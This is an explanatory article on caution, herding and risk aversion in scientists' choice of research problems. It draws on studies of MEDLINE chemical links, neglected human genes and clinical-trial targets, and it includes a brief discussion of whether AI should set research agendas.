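# Conservatism, herding and risk aversion in how scientists choose research problems

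## What conservatism, herding and risk aversion mean in the choice of research problems

Problem choice is a scientist's or research community's decision about which question to work on next. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have long studied it, and large databases of papers and grants now let them do so across entire fields. They usually find that researchers are cautious, mostly extending known work, crowding onto popular topics and rarely trying new combinations. It is harder to settle whether that caution is a mistake or a sensible use of limited time and money.

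How well scientists choose problems matters more now that AI systems can do much of the research, because someone still has to pick the questions. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that people should keep this task, often called agenda-setting, even if AI outperforms them at every core task of science. They hold that a community works out what it values partly by deliberating about what to study, so an AI that picked exactly the right questions would still bypass something important. They compare this to an election, where perfect foreknowledge of the winner would not replace the vote. Their argument does not require people to choose well, but they concede that human judgment "can be biased, captured by narrow interests, or slow". How much this concession weakens their case depends on how badly people have chosen, and why.

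### Three habits that can come apart

Conservatism is a preference for questions close to what people already know or study. A biochemist who has spent ten years on one enzyme and next measures it at a slightly higher temperature is making a conservative choice. This need not be herding, since other scientists may have no interest in the enzyme. It isn't risk aversion either if the alternatives had lower expected value.

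Herding means choosing a topic because others have chosen it, to a greater extent than the topic's own promise justifies. A physicist who starts working on a newly announced material because every rival laboratory is doing so is herding. But the work is hardly conservative, because almost nothing is known about the material, and it is risky, because a rival may well publish first. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) uses the word for the outcome, in which a research programme has a number of researchers "well in excess of the optimum". That can happen without imitation, if many laboratories independently overrate the same idea.

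Risk aversion is a preference for a safer project over a riskier one with the same or a higher expected value. Suppose a chemist can choose between a project certain to bring 10 units of professional reward and one with a one-in-four chance of bringing 60 units and a three-in-four chance of bringing none. The second project is worth 15 units on average. A chemist who chooses the first is risk-averse, even if both projects are equally close to known work and equally popular.

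Researchers can avoid risky projects without being timid about science. In the mathematical model in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024), they are indifferent to scientific risk as such but dislike risk to their livelihood, because a failed project leaves them with little to show. The model expresses this through a utility function that rises more and more slowly as reward grows, so that the first paper matters more to a career than the tenth. If utility is the square root of reward, for example, the safe project gives the chemist √10, or about 3.2, and the gamble gives an average of a quarter of √60, or about 1.9. Success would have to pay 160 rather than 60 for the chemist to be indifferent.

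A scientific community can become cautious without anyone deciding to play safe. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates competition between laboratories. When it is hard to win support for risky projects and to publish them, the laboratories that attempt them earn less credit, and selection can favour their cautious rivals. Selection is more likely to favour risk-taking when the rewards for risky successes are larger.

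Conservatism, herding and risk aversion all concern the balance between exploration (trying untested directions) and exploitation (working further on directions known to produce results). Every field needs some of both, and the historian Thomas Kuhn defended long periods of exploitation. A high share of incremental papers therefore does not by itself show that a field is too conservative.

### Novelty, risk and disruption

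People who complain about cautious science often use "novel", "risky" and "disruptive" interchangeably. Novelty is distance from earlier work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, use "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. They give the example of the claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. It was very novel, and many doctors scoffed, but it was simple to test. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some. By contrast, other scientists judged Judah Folkman's research on how tumours recruit blood vessels so uncertain and so hard to build on that few joined in for over a decade, by which time follow-on work may no longer have counted as novel.

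Risk has several sources. The answer may be disappointing, the experiment may prove unworkable, a rival may finish first, or colleagues may reject a correct result. Ignaz Semmelweis took little technical risk but a great deal of career risk in getting doctors to wash their hands. High-value projects do not always have a low chance of success. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the Human Genome Project looked both very valuable and very likely to succeed when it began.

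Disruption happens after publication, when newer work displaces older work. A paper can join two ideas for the first time without displacing any earlier work.

Some researchers measure novelty by drawing a network of concepts, in which a line joins two concepts once a paper has mentioned both. The more new lines a paper adds, the more novel it is. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) did this with chemicals in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. Azoulay and Greenblatt used the subject headings that librarians attach to biomedical papers, and measured the share of heading pairs that had first appeared together within the previous three years. The method is easy to understand but crude, since two chemicals can appear in the same abstract by accident.

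Another method, which Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses a paper's reference list. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) describes how the method compares the number of times each pair of cited journals occurs together in the literature with the number expected if citations were shuffled at random. If shuffling would produce an average of 100 joint citations, with a standard deviation of 20, and the real number is 40, the pair scores −3 and is unusual. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) calls a paper highly novel when its tenth-percentile score is below zero, meaning that roughly a tenth or more of its pairs are rarer than expected by chance. The median score measures conventionality separately. A paper can therefore be both highly conventional and highly novel if most of its journal pairs are common and a few are unusual.

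Embedding distance is calculated from the text. A language model turns a title and abstract into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Distance is one minus similarity. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) uses 768 numbers per article and measures the distance to the ten closest articles from the previous two years. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) instead uses one minus the average similarity to all earlier proposals funded by the same education division of the US National Science Foundation.

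Whether a proposal counts as novel can depend on which of these measures is used. A proposal in a small but active area of a field may look novel when measured by its distance from the average proposal, but ordinary when measured by its distance from its nearest neighbours. Comparisons between years can also mislead, since an article's nearest neighbours move closer as a literature grows, simply because there are more articles. The information-systems study therefore scores articles only relative to others of the same year, so its scores cannot show whether novelty as a whole is rising or falling.

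The most direct measure of risk is the spread of outcomes, on the theory that bold projects produce both hits and flops. Azoulay and Greenblatt rank each paper from a grant by its citations against papers of the same age, then subtract the grant's lowest percentile from its highest. A grant with papers at the 40th, 50th and 60th percentiles scores 20, and one with papers at the 3rd, 50th and 99th scores 96. Because the score is based on results, it doesn't show what the scientists believed about their odds when they chose the project.

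The disruption index also uses citations. For a given paper, *a* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, *b* is the number that cite both it and at least one of its sources, and *c* is the number that cite at least one source but not the paper. The index is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*) and runs from −1 to 1. If two later papers cite the paper without its sources and one cites it with a source, the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. If seven more papers cite the sources but not the paper, the score drops to 0.1.

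Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, use the three-paper case as an objection, since nobody would call such a paper a breakthrough. They also reanalysed data from a study of scientists' ages and found that the countries with the largest shares of papers scoring above zero were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), against 26.9% for China. They suspect that the index partly picks up referencing habits in small or poorly funded research systems. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, are kinder to it. On their reading a high score means that a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference, much as light bulbs replaced candles, which is a relative kind of innovation. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) locates the general weakness: the index infers intellectual relationships from citations,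 and many citations reflect no such relationship. It seems safest to treat the index as evidence about citing, and to want something else before concluding that a field has stopped producing new ideas. (Azoulay and Greenblatt use it as one of four measures of risk, which rather blurs the distinctions they draw elsewhere.)

### Why concentration does not prove a mistake

When most papers in a field concern a handful of topics, the researchers may be herding, or those may be the best topics. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, name this as the main obstacle to detecting herding, since crowded topics are, other things equal, likely to be important. Separating the two explanations requires a measure of a topic's promise that does not depend on its popularity. For human genes, they use genome-wide scans, which look for links to disease regardless of what biologists have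 already studied. Their theoretical model also suggests that how researchers respond to bad news is a more telling sign. Researchers without career concerns abandon a topic once it stops looking promising, but those with strong career concerns may stay because an active topic brings citations whatever its eventual worth.

Because failed projects often go unpublished, counting papers also understates how many scientists choose bold projects. Suppose 50 chemists choose safe projects and 50 choose bold ones. If 90% of the safe projects and 30% of the bold ones lead to a paper, the journals will contain 45 safe papers and 15 bold ones. Someone counting papers would conclude that a quarter of the chemists chose bold projects, when half did. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data. The effect can be large. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites research on social-science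 experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results.

The same gap makes boldness look more rewarding than it is. If the bold papers average 20 citations and the safe ones 10, bold work seems twice as rewarding. But per project started, the bold chemists average 6 citations and the safe ones 9. Studies of published work can therefore overstate both how cautious scientists are and how much they lose by being cautious.

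Some neglected questions also can't be studied yet because scientists lack an instrument, a dataset or a suitable laboratory animal. Lowery and colleagues find that genes with a counterpart in mice attract more research, even after accounting for the genes' links to disease. A biologist who avoids a gene that can't be studied in mice may be making a good decision.

### Three tests and two arguments

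One of three tests for a charge of excessive caution is whether there was a better option. The alternative must have been feasible at the time, and its expected payoff must account for the chance of failure. Folkman's later vindication does not by itself show that everyone who stayed away was foolish. The comparison must also consider what one more researcher would add, which may be little on a crowded topic even if the topic is excellent. Two cures for the same disease usually do less good than the sum of what each would do alone.

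Another test is who bore the risk. If a funder supports a hundred projects like the chemist's, with independent outcomes, the safe portfolio yields 1,000. The risky one yields 1,500 on average and beats the safe one about 98 times in 100. The safe project is therefore a poor choice for the funder, even though it protects the chemist. Azoulay and Greenblatt make the general point that funders can pool risks that individuals cannot, but they add that scientists may be overconfident about their own projects, which could justify some extra scepticism towards risky proposals.

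The remaining test is whether scientists would have chosen differently under a different institution. New career rules might help if the obstacle is the reward system, but not if it is a missing instrument. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the scientific community cannot tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the researcher made too little effort, so it rewards results, and researchers respond by choosing safe projects. A planner who cared mostly about progress could change that by making the rewards for major discoveries large enough, but scientists would be worse off.

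Two opposed arguments about AI start from this evidence. One is that people's record of choosing problems weakens the case for letting them set the research agenda. If people choose badly because they need jobs, copy each other and can read only so much, a machine free of those limits might choose better. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, by connecting two bodies of literature that no published paper had joined. King explains that no human can read and integrate everything relevant. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) goes further and proposes AI systems designed to search a field's blind spots.

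The opposing argument is that AI trained on the human record inherits its faults. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successes minus the share that hold up. In psychology the figures are roughly 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points, so a system trained on that literature learns from a distorted record of what works. *The Alien Space of Science* itself accepts that models trained to imitate human work tend towards ideas people would have reached anyway. There is also some early evidence of narrowness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent choose its own question in five runs, within a broad area set by a person, and four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite data. But the instructions called for recent technology, accessible outputs and answers the agent could check against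 public data, so the agent may have been choosing feasible work, like the biologist with the mouse genes.

Both arguments assume that researchers' past choices of problems were seriously flawed. If researchers crowded into the same areas mainly because the prospects there were good, their choices were less flawed, and a machine would have fewer flaws to inherit.

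## Biomedical chemistry: how often scientists test new links between molecules

Cautious choices are relatively easy to count in biomedical chemistry, because a list of the molecules in a paper is a fair guide to its subject. Since 1980, indexers at the US National Library of Medicine have attached such lists to papers in MEDLINE, its biomedical research database. Foster and colleagues used 6,455,756 MEDLINE abstracts from 1934 to 2008, each tagged with at least two chemicals, to study how often scientists connect molecules that nobody has connected before.

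In their network of chemicals, a link appears the year after a paper's tags first pair two chemicals, and it never lapses. A paper with six chemicals contains 15 pairs, so it counts as 15 choices. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links. An algorithm then sorted the chemicals into clusters. It follows an imaginary walker who moves along the links at random, and groups together the chemicals among which the walker lingers. The clusters correspond roughly to subfields. Every link in a newly published paper then falls into one of five classes:

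| Class | What the paper connects |
|---|---|
| Jump | A pair in which at least one chemical is new to the network |
| New consolidation | Two known chemicals in the same cluster, for the first time |
| New bridge | Two known chemicals in different clusters, for the first time |
| Repeat consolidation | Two chemicals in the same cluster that an earlier paper had linked |
| Repeat bridge | Two chemicals in different clusters that an earlier paper had linked |

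For example, one 2007 paper reported that a short chain of amino acids protects nerve cells against the poison kainic acid. Both substances belonged to the same neurobiology cluster and no earlier paper had linked them, so the link was a new consolidation.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of published links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of chemicals in MEDLINE's tags grew about tenfold between 1980 and 2008. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals. Untried links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008.

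These figures come from a 2013 preprint. The *American Sociological Review* published the study in 2015, and the main numbers match. PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015) gives the same years and more than 6.4 million publications, and UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) gives the same ratio of six to one, stable over 25 years. The UChicago release describes this as a ratio of studies, but in the preprint it is a ratio of links. A paper with 14 familiar pairs and one new pair adds 14 repeats to the count, yet most chemists would call it a new project, so the share of papers with something new in them is probably well above 14%.

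The ratio is also weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems. A link counts as new only the first time a paper mentions it, so if papers mentioned the average pair seven times, only about 14% of mentions would be new. Six further papers on a pair of molecules are not obviously too many, especially since a "repeat" need not repeat anyone's experiment. In *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, Ball points out that a researcher can usefully work out how a known drug acts without adding any link to the network. Some new links also don't reflect real discoveries, because the two molecules appear in the same paper only by accident.

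Foster and colleagues consider the stability of the shares more important. They fitted a model in which an imaginary scientist picks at random from the available links, with a separate weight for each kind. The weight on known links, relative to untried ones, rose sharply over the period. It had to rise, because untried pairs multiplied while the shares remained stable. They conclude that scientists missed a growing number of opportunities, even if chemists can dismiss the overwhelming majority of untried pairs without doing an experiment.

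Whether that is right depends on what share of untried pairs are worth testing, which nobody has measured for the whole network. If 1% were worth testing in both years, there were 22 such pairs for every 100 known links in 1983 and 188 in 2008, and chemists did pass up a growing opportunity. But a network that grows by adding obscure chemicals may gain mostly pairs that are not worth testing. If the share worth testing fell from 1% in 1983 to about 0.12% in 2008, the opportunity did not grow relative to the number of known links.

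Drug interactions give some idea of how thinly the good pairs are spread. In *A network inference method for large-scale unsupervised identification of novel drug-drug interactions* (2014), someone who tested pairs at random would need roughly 55 to 100 experiments to find each real interaction. An algorithm that chose pairs by studying the known network did far better. In a simulated search it needed only 16 tests to find 11 of the 15 recorded interactions of acetophenazine, an antipsychotic drug. Existing knowledge is evidently a good guide to where to look next, which counts in favour of chemists who stay close to it. (The algorithm had an easier task than a real chemist, though, because it was looking for interactions that people had already found.)

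### What a new link is worth to a scientist

Papers containing rarer kinds of link received more citations. When one kind was ten times less likely than another, papers containing it received 2.26 more citations on average in the three years after publication. Their citation counts also varied more, so they were more likely to receive either very many citations or very few.

A scientist starting a project has to weigh those extra citations against the extra chance of having nothing to publish. To make the comparison, Foster and colleagues sorted whole papers into three groups. Repeat projects contain only known links, new projects contain at least one new link between known chemicals, and jump projects contain at least one new chemical. From 1983 to 2002, repeat projects averaged 8.38 citations, new projects 11.00 and jump projects 12.90. The expected return on a project is its probability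 *p* of leading to a paper, multiplied by the average citations for its type. Someone who cares only about citations therefore breaks even on a new project when

*p*(new) × 11.00 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38

which means that new projects must succeed at least 76% as often as repeats. For jumps the figure is 8.38 / 12.90, or 65%. If nine in ten repeat projects lead to a paper, a new project needs a success rate of about 69%, and a jump needs about 58%.

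Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that risky projects do that well, and conclude that a scientist who wants citations should usually choose a repeat. They put this more strongly in the journal version, writing that the extra reward "does not compensate for the risk of failing to publish" (quoted in IFLScience's *Cautious Topic Choice Hurting Science*). But MEDLINE contains no failed projects, so the data cannot show whether real projects fall above or below the 76% threshold.

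Some laboratories keep records of every experimental trial in a project, including trials that never led to a published structure. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how laboratories divide their resources, uses such records. Researchers could use similar records from chemists to compare the success rates of new and repeat projects directly.

The citation averages may also overstate the bonus for novelty, which would put the true break-even point higher. A paper that mentions many chemicals is more likely to include a new pair by chance, and it may be a larger study that would have attracted more citations anyway. On the other hand, a chemist whose new link fails can sometimes salvage a modest paper from the same experiments, so the gamble is less risky than the formula implies.

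If Foster and colleagues are right about the odds, these chemists are conservative without being risk-averse, because the safe project has the higher expected return. Foster and colleagues argue that some scientists test new links anyway for a chance at a place in history, and borrow Kuhn's phrase "essential tension" for the conflict between that ambition and the need for steady output.

To test this, Foster and colleagues compiled a list of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and traced 7,594 winners and the 241,176 papers they published in the 30 years before their awards. These papers contained more jumps and new consolidations than the literature as a whole. The increase was small in absolute terms but substantial relative to the low baseline. Winners of the most elite prizes, including the Nobels, also introduced new chemicals and new links within clusters more often than typical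 scientists. Foster and colleagues suggest that a new link inside a cluster does well because an established community is there to notice it. If so, the boldness that wins prizes more often involves telling one's own subfield something unexpected than joining distant subfields.

The prize data fit the gambling explanation but don't establish it. The list of winners omits scientists who took risks and failed, so the comparison is weak evidence of anyone's odds at the outset. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, choose them with more foresight or are simply luckier.

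### Simulating a faster search

Choices that are sensible for each scientist can still be wasteful for science, and Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) tried to work out how wasteful in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. Their network drew on more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents, involving over 30,000 molecules, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*. They used a molecule's number of links to measure its importance, and the distance between two molecules in the network to measure how hard it would be to connect them. For example, two molecules that share a neighbour are two steps apart, so connecting them counts as easier than connecting two molecules that are five steps apart.

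They then described a research strategy with five parameters, including how strongly it favours well-connected molecules, and found the values that best matched the published record. The typical strategy was to build up knowledge around important molecules, and it became more conservative over the three decades.

Next they used a supercomputer to test thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network. They considered a strategy more efficient if it needed fewer experiments to uncover a given share of the links that scientists had published.

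In a young field, a conservative strategy works best because many experiments around an important molecule will reveal something new. As the field matures, it becomes more efficient to take more risks and test more distant pairs of molecules. Biomedical scientists instead took fewer risks over time. James Evans, a sociologist who worked on both studies, said in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) that he would have expected them to shift towards riskier experiments as the returns on the obvious ones diminished. Rzhetsky and colleagues describe the best alternative strategies as "much more efficient" than actual practice at exploring mature networks.

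An invented example shows why a subfield's maturity matters. Suppose a subfield has 100 real links, and its laboratories choose among them at random, regardless of what others have reported. Finding a new link takes 1.25 experiments on average when 20 are known, 10 when 90 are known, and 100 when 99 are known. If distant pairs have a one-in-five chance of being linked, the laboratories should switch to them once more than 80 links are known. If the chance is one in 55, as it may be for drug pairs chosen at random, they should wait until 99 are known. The point at which a field becomes too conservative therefore depends heavily on how likely distant pairs are to be linked.

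The simulation's scoring limits what one can infer from it. It counts every link equally, whether or not the link led to a treatment. It gives no credit for true links that nobody has published, so it measures only how quickly scientists could have found what they did find, not what bolder chemists might have found instead. It also treats repeated experiments as wasted effort, which seems too harsh because many published results do not hold up, and a second test can be more useful than the first report of another link.

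Other models also give reason to doubt that distance is valuable in itself. In simulations by Dubova (2021), agents that looked for novel observations ended up with an unrepresentative picture of the world, and choosing experiments at random worked better for building theories. This doesn't contradict the chemistry result, because building a good theory is a different aim from finding as many links as possible. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2024) assume that novelty makes an answer both more valuable and harder to find, and conclude that the benefits of discoveries do not rise steadily with novelty. They do find that it can help to occasionally pursue a question further from existing knowledge than looks worthwhile in the short run, because later researchers can fill in the gap.

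Rzhetsky and colleagues also found that discovery would speed up if scientists published their failures. This recommendation seems more reliable than the advice to take more risks, because it does not depend on distant pairs of molecules being promising. If five laboratories test the same useless pair because none of them reports the result, most of that work is wasted, whatever strategy the field follows.

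### Why chemists stay close to what they know

In both studies, the researchers blame the reward system. Evans argues that scientists who depend on funding for one project at a time cannot spread their risks as a venture capitalist does, and that they must publish steadily to win tenure. Rzhetsky and colleagues therefore want funders to support people instead of projects, and institutions to judge groups instead of individuals.

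That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Daniele Fanelli, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works and had no part in the study, told Inside Science that because the study is observational, the scientists may have had good scientific reasons for their conservative choices. John Ioannidis, also at Stanford, told the same outlet that synthesis and stepwise progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation, though he shared the worry about incentives in biomedicine. Separating the two explanations would require comparing similar chemists working under different career rules, or finding a field where the rules changed but the science did not.

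Drug development offers a partial check on whether academic careers explain this caution, because companies run many clinical trials and care more about sales than citations. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) found that trials also keep returning to proteins that earlier trials had targeted, and that exploration seldom goes beyond proteins that interact with heavily studied ones. Its abstract, as quoted in Rinesi's *The AI killer app isn't answers*, estimates that targeting every protein a drug could act on would take 170 years at the current pace. Companies may have good reasons of cost and safety for this, or they may be following the academic literature, but a professor's need for tenure cannot directly explain their choices.

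Scientists may also overlook good combinations because they never come across the relevant facts. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* tracked how scientists combine published facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries. Scientists used only a small percentage of the available facts, and that percentage changed little over time, much like the stable shares in the chemical network. According to the study, many of the unused combinations may have given negative results. But scientists also combined facts sooner when those facts were close together in the citation network, which suggests that what they happened to read affected what they discovered. Some of this effect is probably harmless, since papers that cite one another tend to cover related things, which are more likely to interact.

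None of these studies measures whether the neglected work would have done more good, and citations are a poor substitute because they partly reflect how many people already work on a topic. Lixia Yao and colleagues, whose research Nautilus describes, instead compared medical research with the burden of disease. They found that past allocations and research influence how the United States distributes biomedical resources far more than current health needs do. This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the count of repeated links, because a disease's toll on patients does not depend on how many scientists study it.

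## Human genes: why most research concerns a small minority of them

It is hard to judge whether chemists are too cautious, because nobody knows how many untested pairs of molecules deserve an experiment. Geneticists choose from a much shorter list. Since the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, they have had a nearly complete catalogue of the roughly 19,000 human genes that carry instructions for making proteins, and most of these genes presumably do something useful. Geneticists can also use genome-wide experiments, which test thousands of genes at once, to judge how promising an obscure gene is.

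Most research on human genes concerns only about 2,000 of them. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined data from 36 sources to find out why. They found that 27% of genes had never received the equivalent of one full paper.

### What predicts a gene's popularity

Stoeger and colleagues gathered 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much of its protein is found in cells. They trained a machine-learning model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers about each of the other 10%, repeating this at least 400 times with different random splits. The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers of papers.

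The Spearman correlation here compares the ranking of genes by predicted number of papers with their ranking by actual number. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. A correlation of 0.64 means the model would correctly pick the more studied of two random genes roughly 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that used only 15 of the features scored 0.61, or about 72%, so the other 415 added very little.

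The 15 features include the abundance of a gene's products in various tissues, the electric charge of its protein, and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Stoeger and colleagues argue that these features mattered because they made some genes easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. An abundant protein is easier to detect, for example. This explanation doesn't fit every feature, though. Biologists have a good reason to study a gene if mutations in it do serious harm, even if the gene is hard to study.

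Genes that were popular early also stayed popular. The genes that biologists had reported on by 1991 make up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, so on average they received about five times as many papers that year as the others. Adding the year of a gene's first report to the model raised the correlation to 0.75. Adding the number of papers on the gene's counterparts in other species instead raised it to 0.87. Even among closely related genes, such as AKT1 and AKT2, the first member of a family tends to have more papers than the second.

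### Importance and attention

The most studied genes tend to be more important than others, but this may not fully explain their popularity. Stoeger and colleagues used two signs of importance: whether people can do without a working copy of the gene, and whether genome-wide scans link it to a disease or other trait. The most studied genes were about three to five times more likely to show these signs, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least studied.

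Whether that gap is wasteful depends on how quickly the value of additional papers on a gene declines. Suppose a popular gene is three to five times as valuable as an obscure one. If each doubling of the papers on a gene adds the same amount of knowledge, the popular gene should get three to five times as many papers, and 13 times is too many. But if knowledge grows with the square root of the number of papers, papers should be divided in proportion to the square of each gene's value. The popular gene should then get nine to 25 times as many, and 13 is reasonable. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

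Funding provides better evidence that concentrating on so few genes is a mistake. A model based on the genes' features and the dates of early research on their counterparts in other species predicted spending by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features that describe known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73, and a model using the disease links alone reached 0.43. Even that figure may overstate how closely funding follows a gene's importance to disease, because disease databases probably favour well-studied genes, where biologists have looked harder for links.

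Some neglected genes were also clearly promising. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, yet nobody followed up on it until shortly before 2018. Experiments then showed that it affects the stability of the junctions between cells in the body's linings.

### Where neglected genes drop out

A gene could remain obscure because experiments never flag it, because the scientists whose experiments flag it don't pursue it, or because later scientists ignore their results. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson and colleagues, 2024) compared the genes flagged in large experiments with those named in the titles or abstracts of the resulting papers.

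| Type of experiment | Studies | Genes flagged | Genes named | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 0.9% |
| Disabling genes to see the effect (CRISPR screens) | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Finding which proteins bind to one another | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 3.9% |
| Scanning genomes for links to traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 39.6% |

The experiments often flagged little-studied genes, but researchers mostly named well-studied ones in their write-ups. Later papers that cited these experiments also focused mostly on well-studied genes. Richardson and colleagues conclude that little-studied genes drop out mainly between the experiment and the write-up.

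The authors were probably less timid than the figures suggest. The studies of gene activity flagged nearly every gene in the genome at least once, so the fact that a gene was flagged is little reason to study it, and no abstract has room for thousands of names. Naming a familiar gene can also reassure readers that the experiment worked. *Human genes*, a 2018 commentary on the work of Stoeger and colleagues, describes the typical result as a slide of an impenetrable network diagram with a few well-known genes picked out as validation. Genome scans flag fewer genes, and their authors named about 40% of them. But the genes flagged by these scans also tend to be popular already, and the median one was better studied than 75% of all genes.

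Richardson and colleagues also searched the literature for reasons scientists might pass over a gene, and found data to test 45 of them. In at least one type of experiment, 33 of these factors were associated with whether authors named a flagged gene. They include the gene's length, earlier patents and the availability of research materials. Many of the factors overlap, so they are not 33 separate causes. Among the factors that vary by degree, the best predictor was the number of papers already published about the gene.

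### What it costs to study an obscure gene

Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations, although scientists who avoid obscure genes may fear that nobody will cite their papers. When they examined 602 disease-related subject headings separately, a gene's popularity had a statistically significant relationship with citations in 29, and in 27 of those, papers on less popular genes received more citations. Genome-wide studies showed no significant difference, so their authors had little to gain or lose by naming an obscure gene.

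As in chemistry, citation counts leave out projects that never became papers. Career outcomes may reflect some of these failures. Stoeger and colleagues examined whether junior scientists went on to lead their own research, which they inferred from later papers listing the scientist as last author. Those who had published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to become research leaders. Scientists who worked on moderately popular genes did about as well as those who worked on the most popular ones, so the disadvantage seems to fall mainly on people who choose very obscure genes. This is only a correlation, and students in weaker laboratories may be more likely to work on such genes. Still, a topic could produce well-cited papers and poor careers if the papers take longer or the projects fail more often.

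The NIH has grants for exploratory research that do not require preliminary results. Stoeger and colleagues found that work funded by these grants showed the same imbalance, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications. Grants for innovative research and for training showed much the same pattern. Grant review may still contribute to the imbalance, but dropping the requirement for preliminary results was not enough to move scientists to new genes.

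### Drug trials return to the same proteins

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so scientists' choice of genes to study affects which drugs are developed. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* collected records of 356,403 trials from 1975 to 2020 and matched about 127,000 of them to known drugs. More than 96% of the trials concerned proteins that earlier trials had targeted. The tested drugs act on only 12% of human proteins, and on 22% of those that a drug could plausibly affect.

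The 96% figure is weaker evidence of conservatism than it seems. A drug normally goes through several phases of trials, and only the first can test a new target. Half of the trials involved only drugs that regulators had already approved. The study also counts proteins that a drug affects incidentally. Four proteins that transport drugs or break them down appear in 66% of the trials, and few companies would have chosen them as targets. However, the researchers report that the main findings hold when only intended targets are counted.

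The choice of targets for new drugs is more telling. A protein that ten drugs already target has eight times the odds of becoming the target of another as a protein that no drug targets. The researchers simulated a strategy that favours untested proteins adjacent to tested ones, and it reached 4,055 targets, compared with 1,121 in a simulation of current practice. But these figures are counts of proteins tested, not treatments found, and the researchers acknowledge that some neglected proteins lack a suitable animal model or a likely market.

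Genetic evidence is another way to check those choices. *Disease stages and therapeutic hypotheses* (2022) examined trials for four neurodegenerative diseases. Of 577 trials that tested a new therapeutic idea, 148 had a target supported by human genetics. Genetically supported trials did not grow as a share of all drug trials as genetic discoveries accumulated. Delay may partly explain this, since *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* reports an average wait of 16 years between a protein's discovery and its first trial.

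### Habit and missing tools

Biologists may neglect a gene out of habit or because they lack the materials to study it. Stoeger and colleagues give habit much of the blame. For 83% of the genes without a full paper about them, public databases already held a useful lead, such as a counterpart in fruit flies or a visible effect when researchers silenced the gene. A quarter had at least three kinds of this data. The technical limits that hid these genes in the 1980s would therefore not stop most biologists from studying them now, though they may still lack materials such as a working antibody.

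Scientists' habits are easier to see when they study a new disease, because it has no literature of its own. In 2020, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported that scientists had so far ignored genes that genome-wide data linked to COVID-19, unless the genes were already well studied for other reasons. But this was early in the pandemic, and follow-up experiments take time.

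Habit and missing tools reinforce each other. The best yes-or-no predictor of whether authors would name a flagged gene was whether a large shared catalogue offered a plasmid for it. (A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene.) Richardson and colleagues suspect this is partly because laboratories make plasmids for genes they already study. A missing plasmid is a real obstacle for a single laboratory, so choosing another gene may be sensible, but a funder could pay for plasmids for every gene.

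### What happened when AlphaFold removed one obstacle

AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is an example of a missing tool suddenly becoming available. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which can take years and cost $100,000 or more to determine by experiment. In July 2021 DeepMind released 365,000 predicted shapes, including those of almost all human proteins, and a year later it had released more than 200 million.

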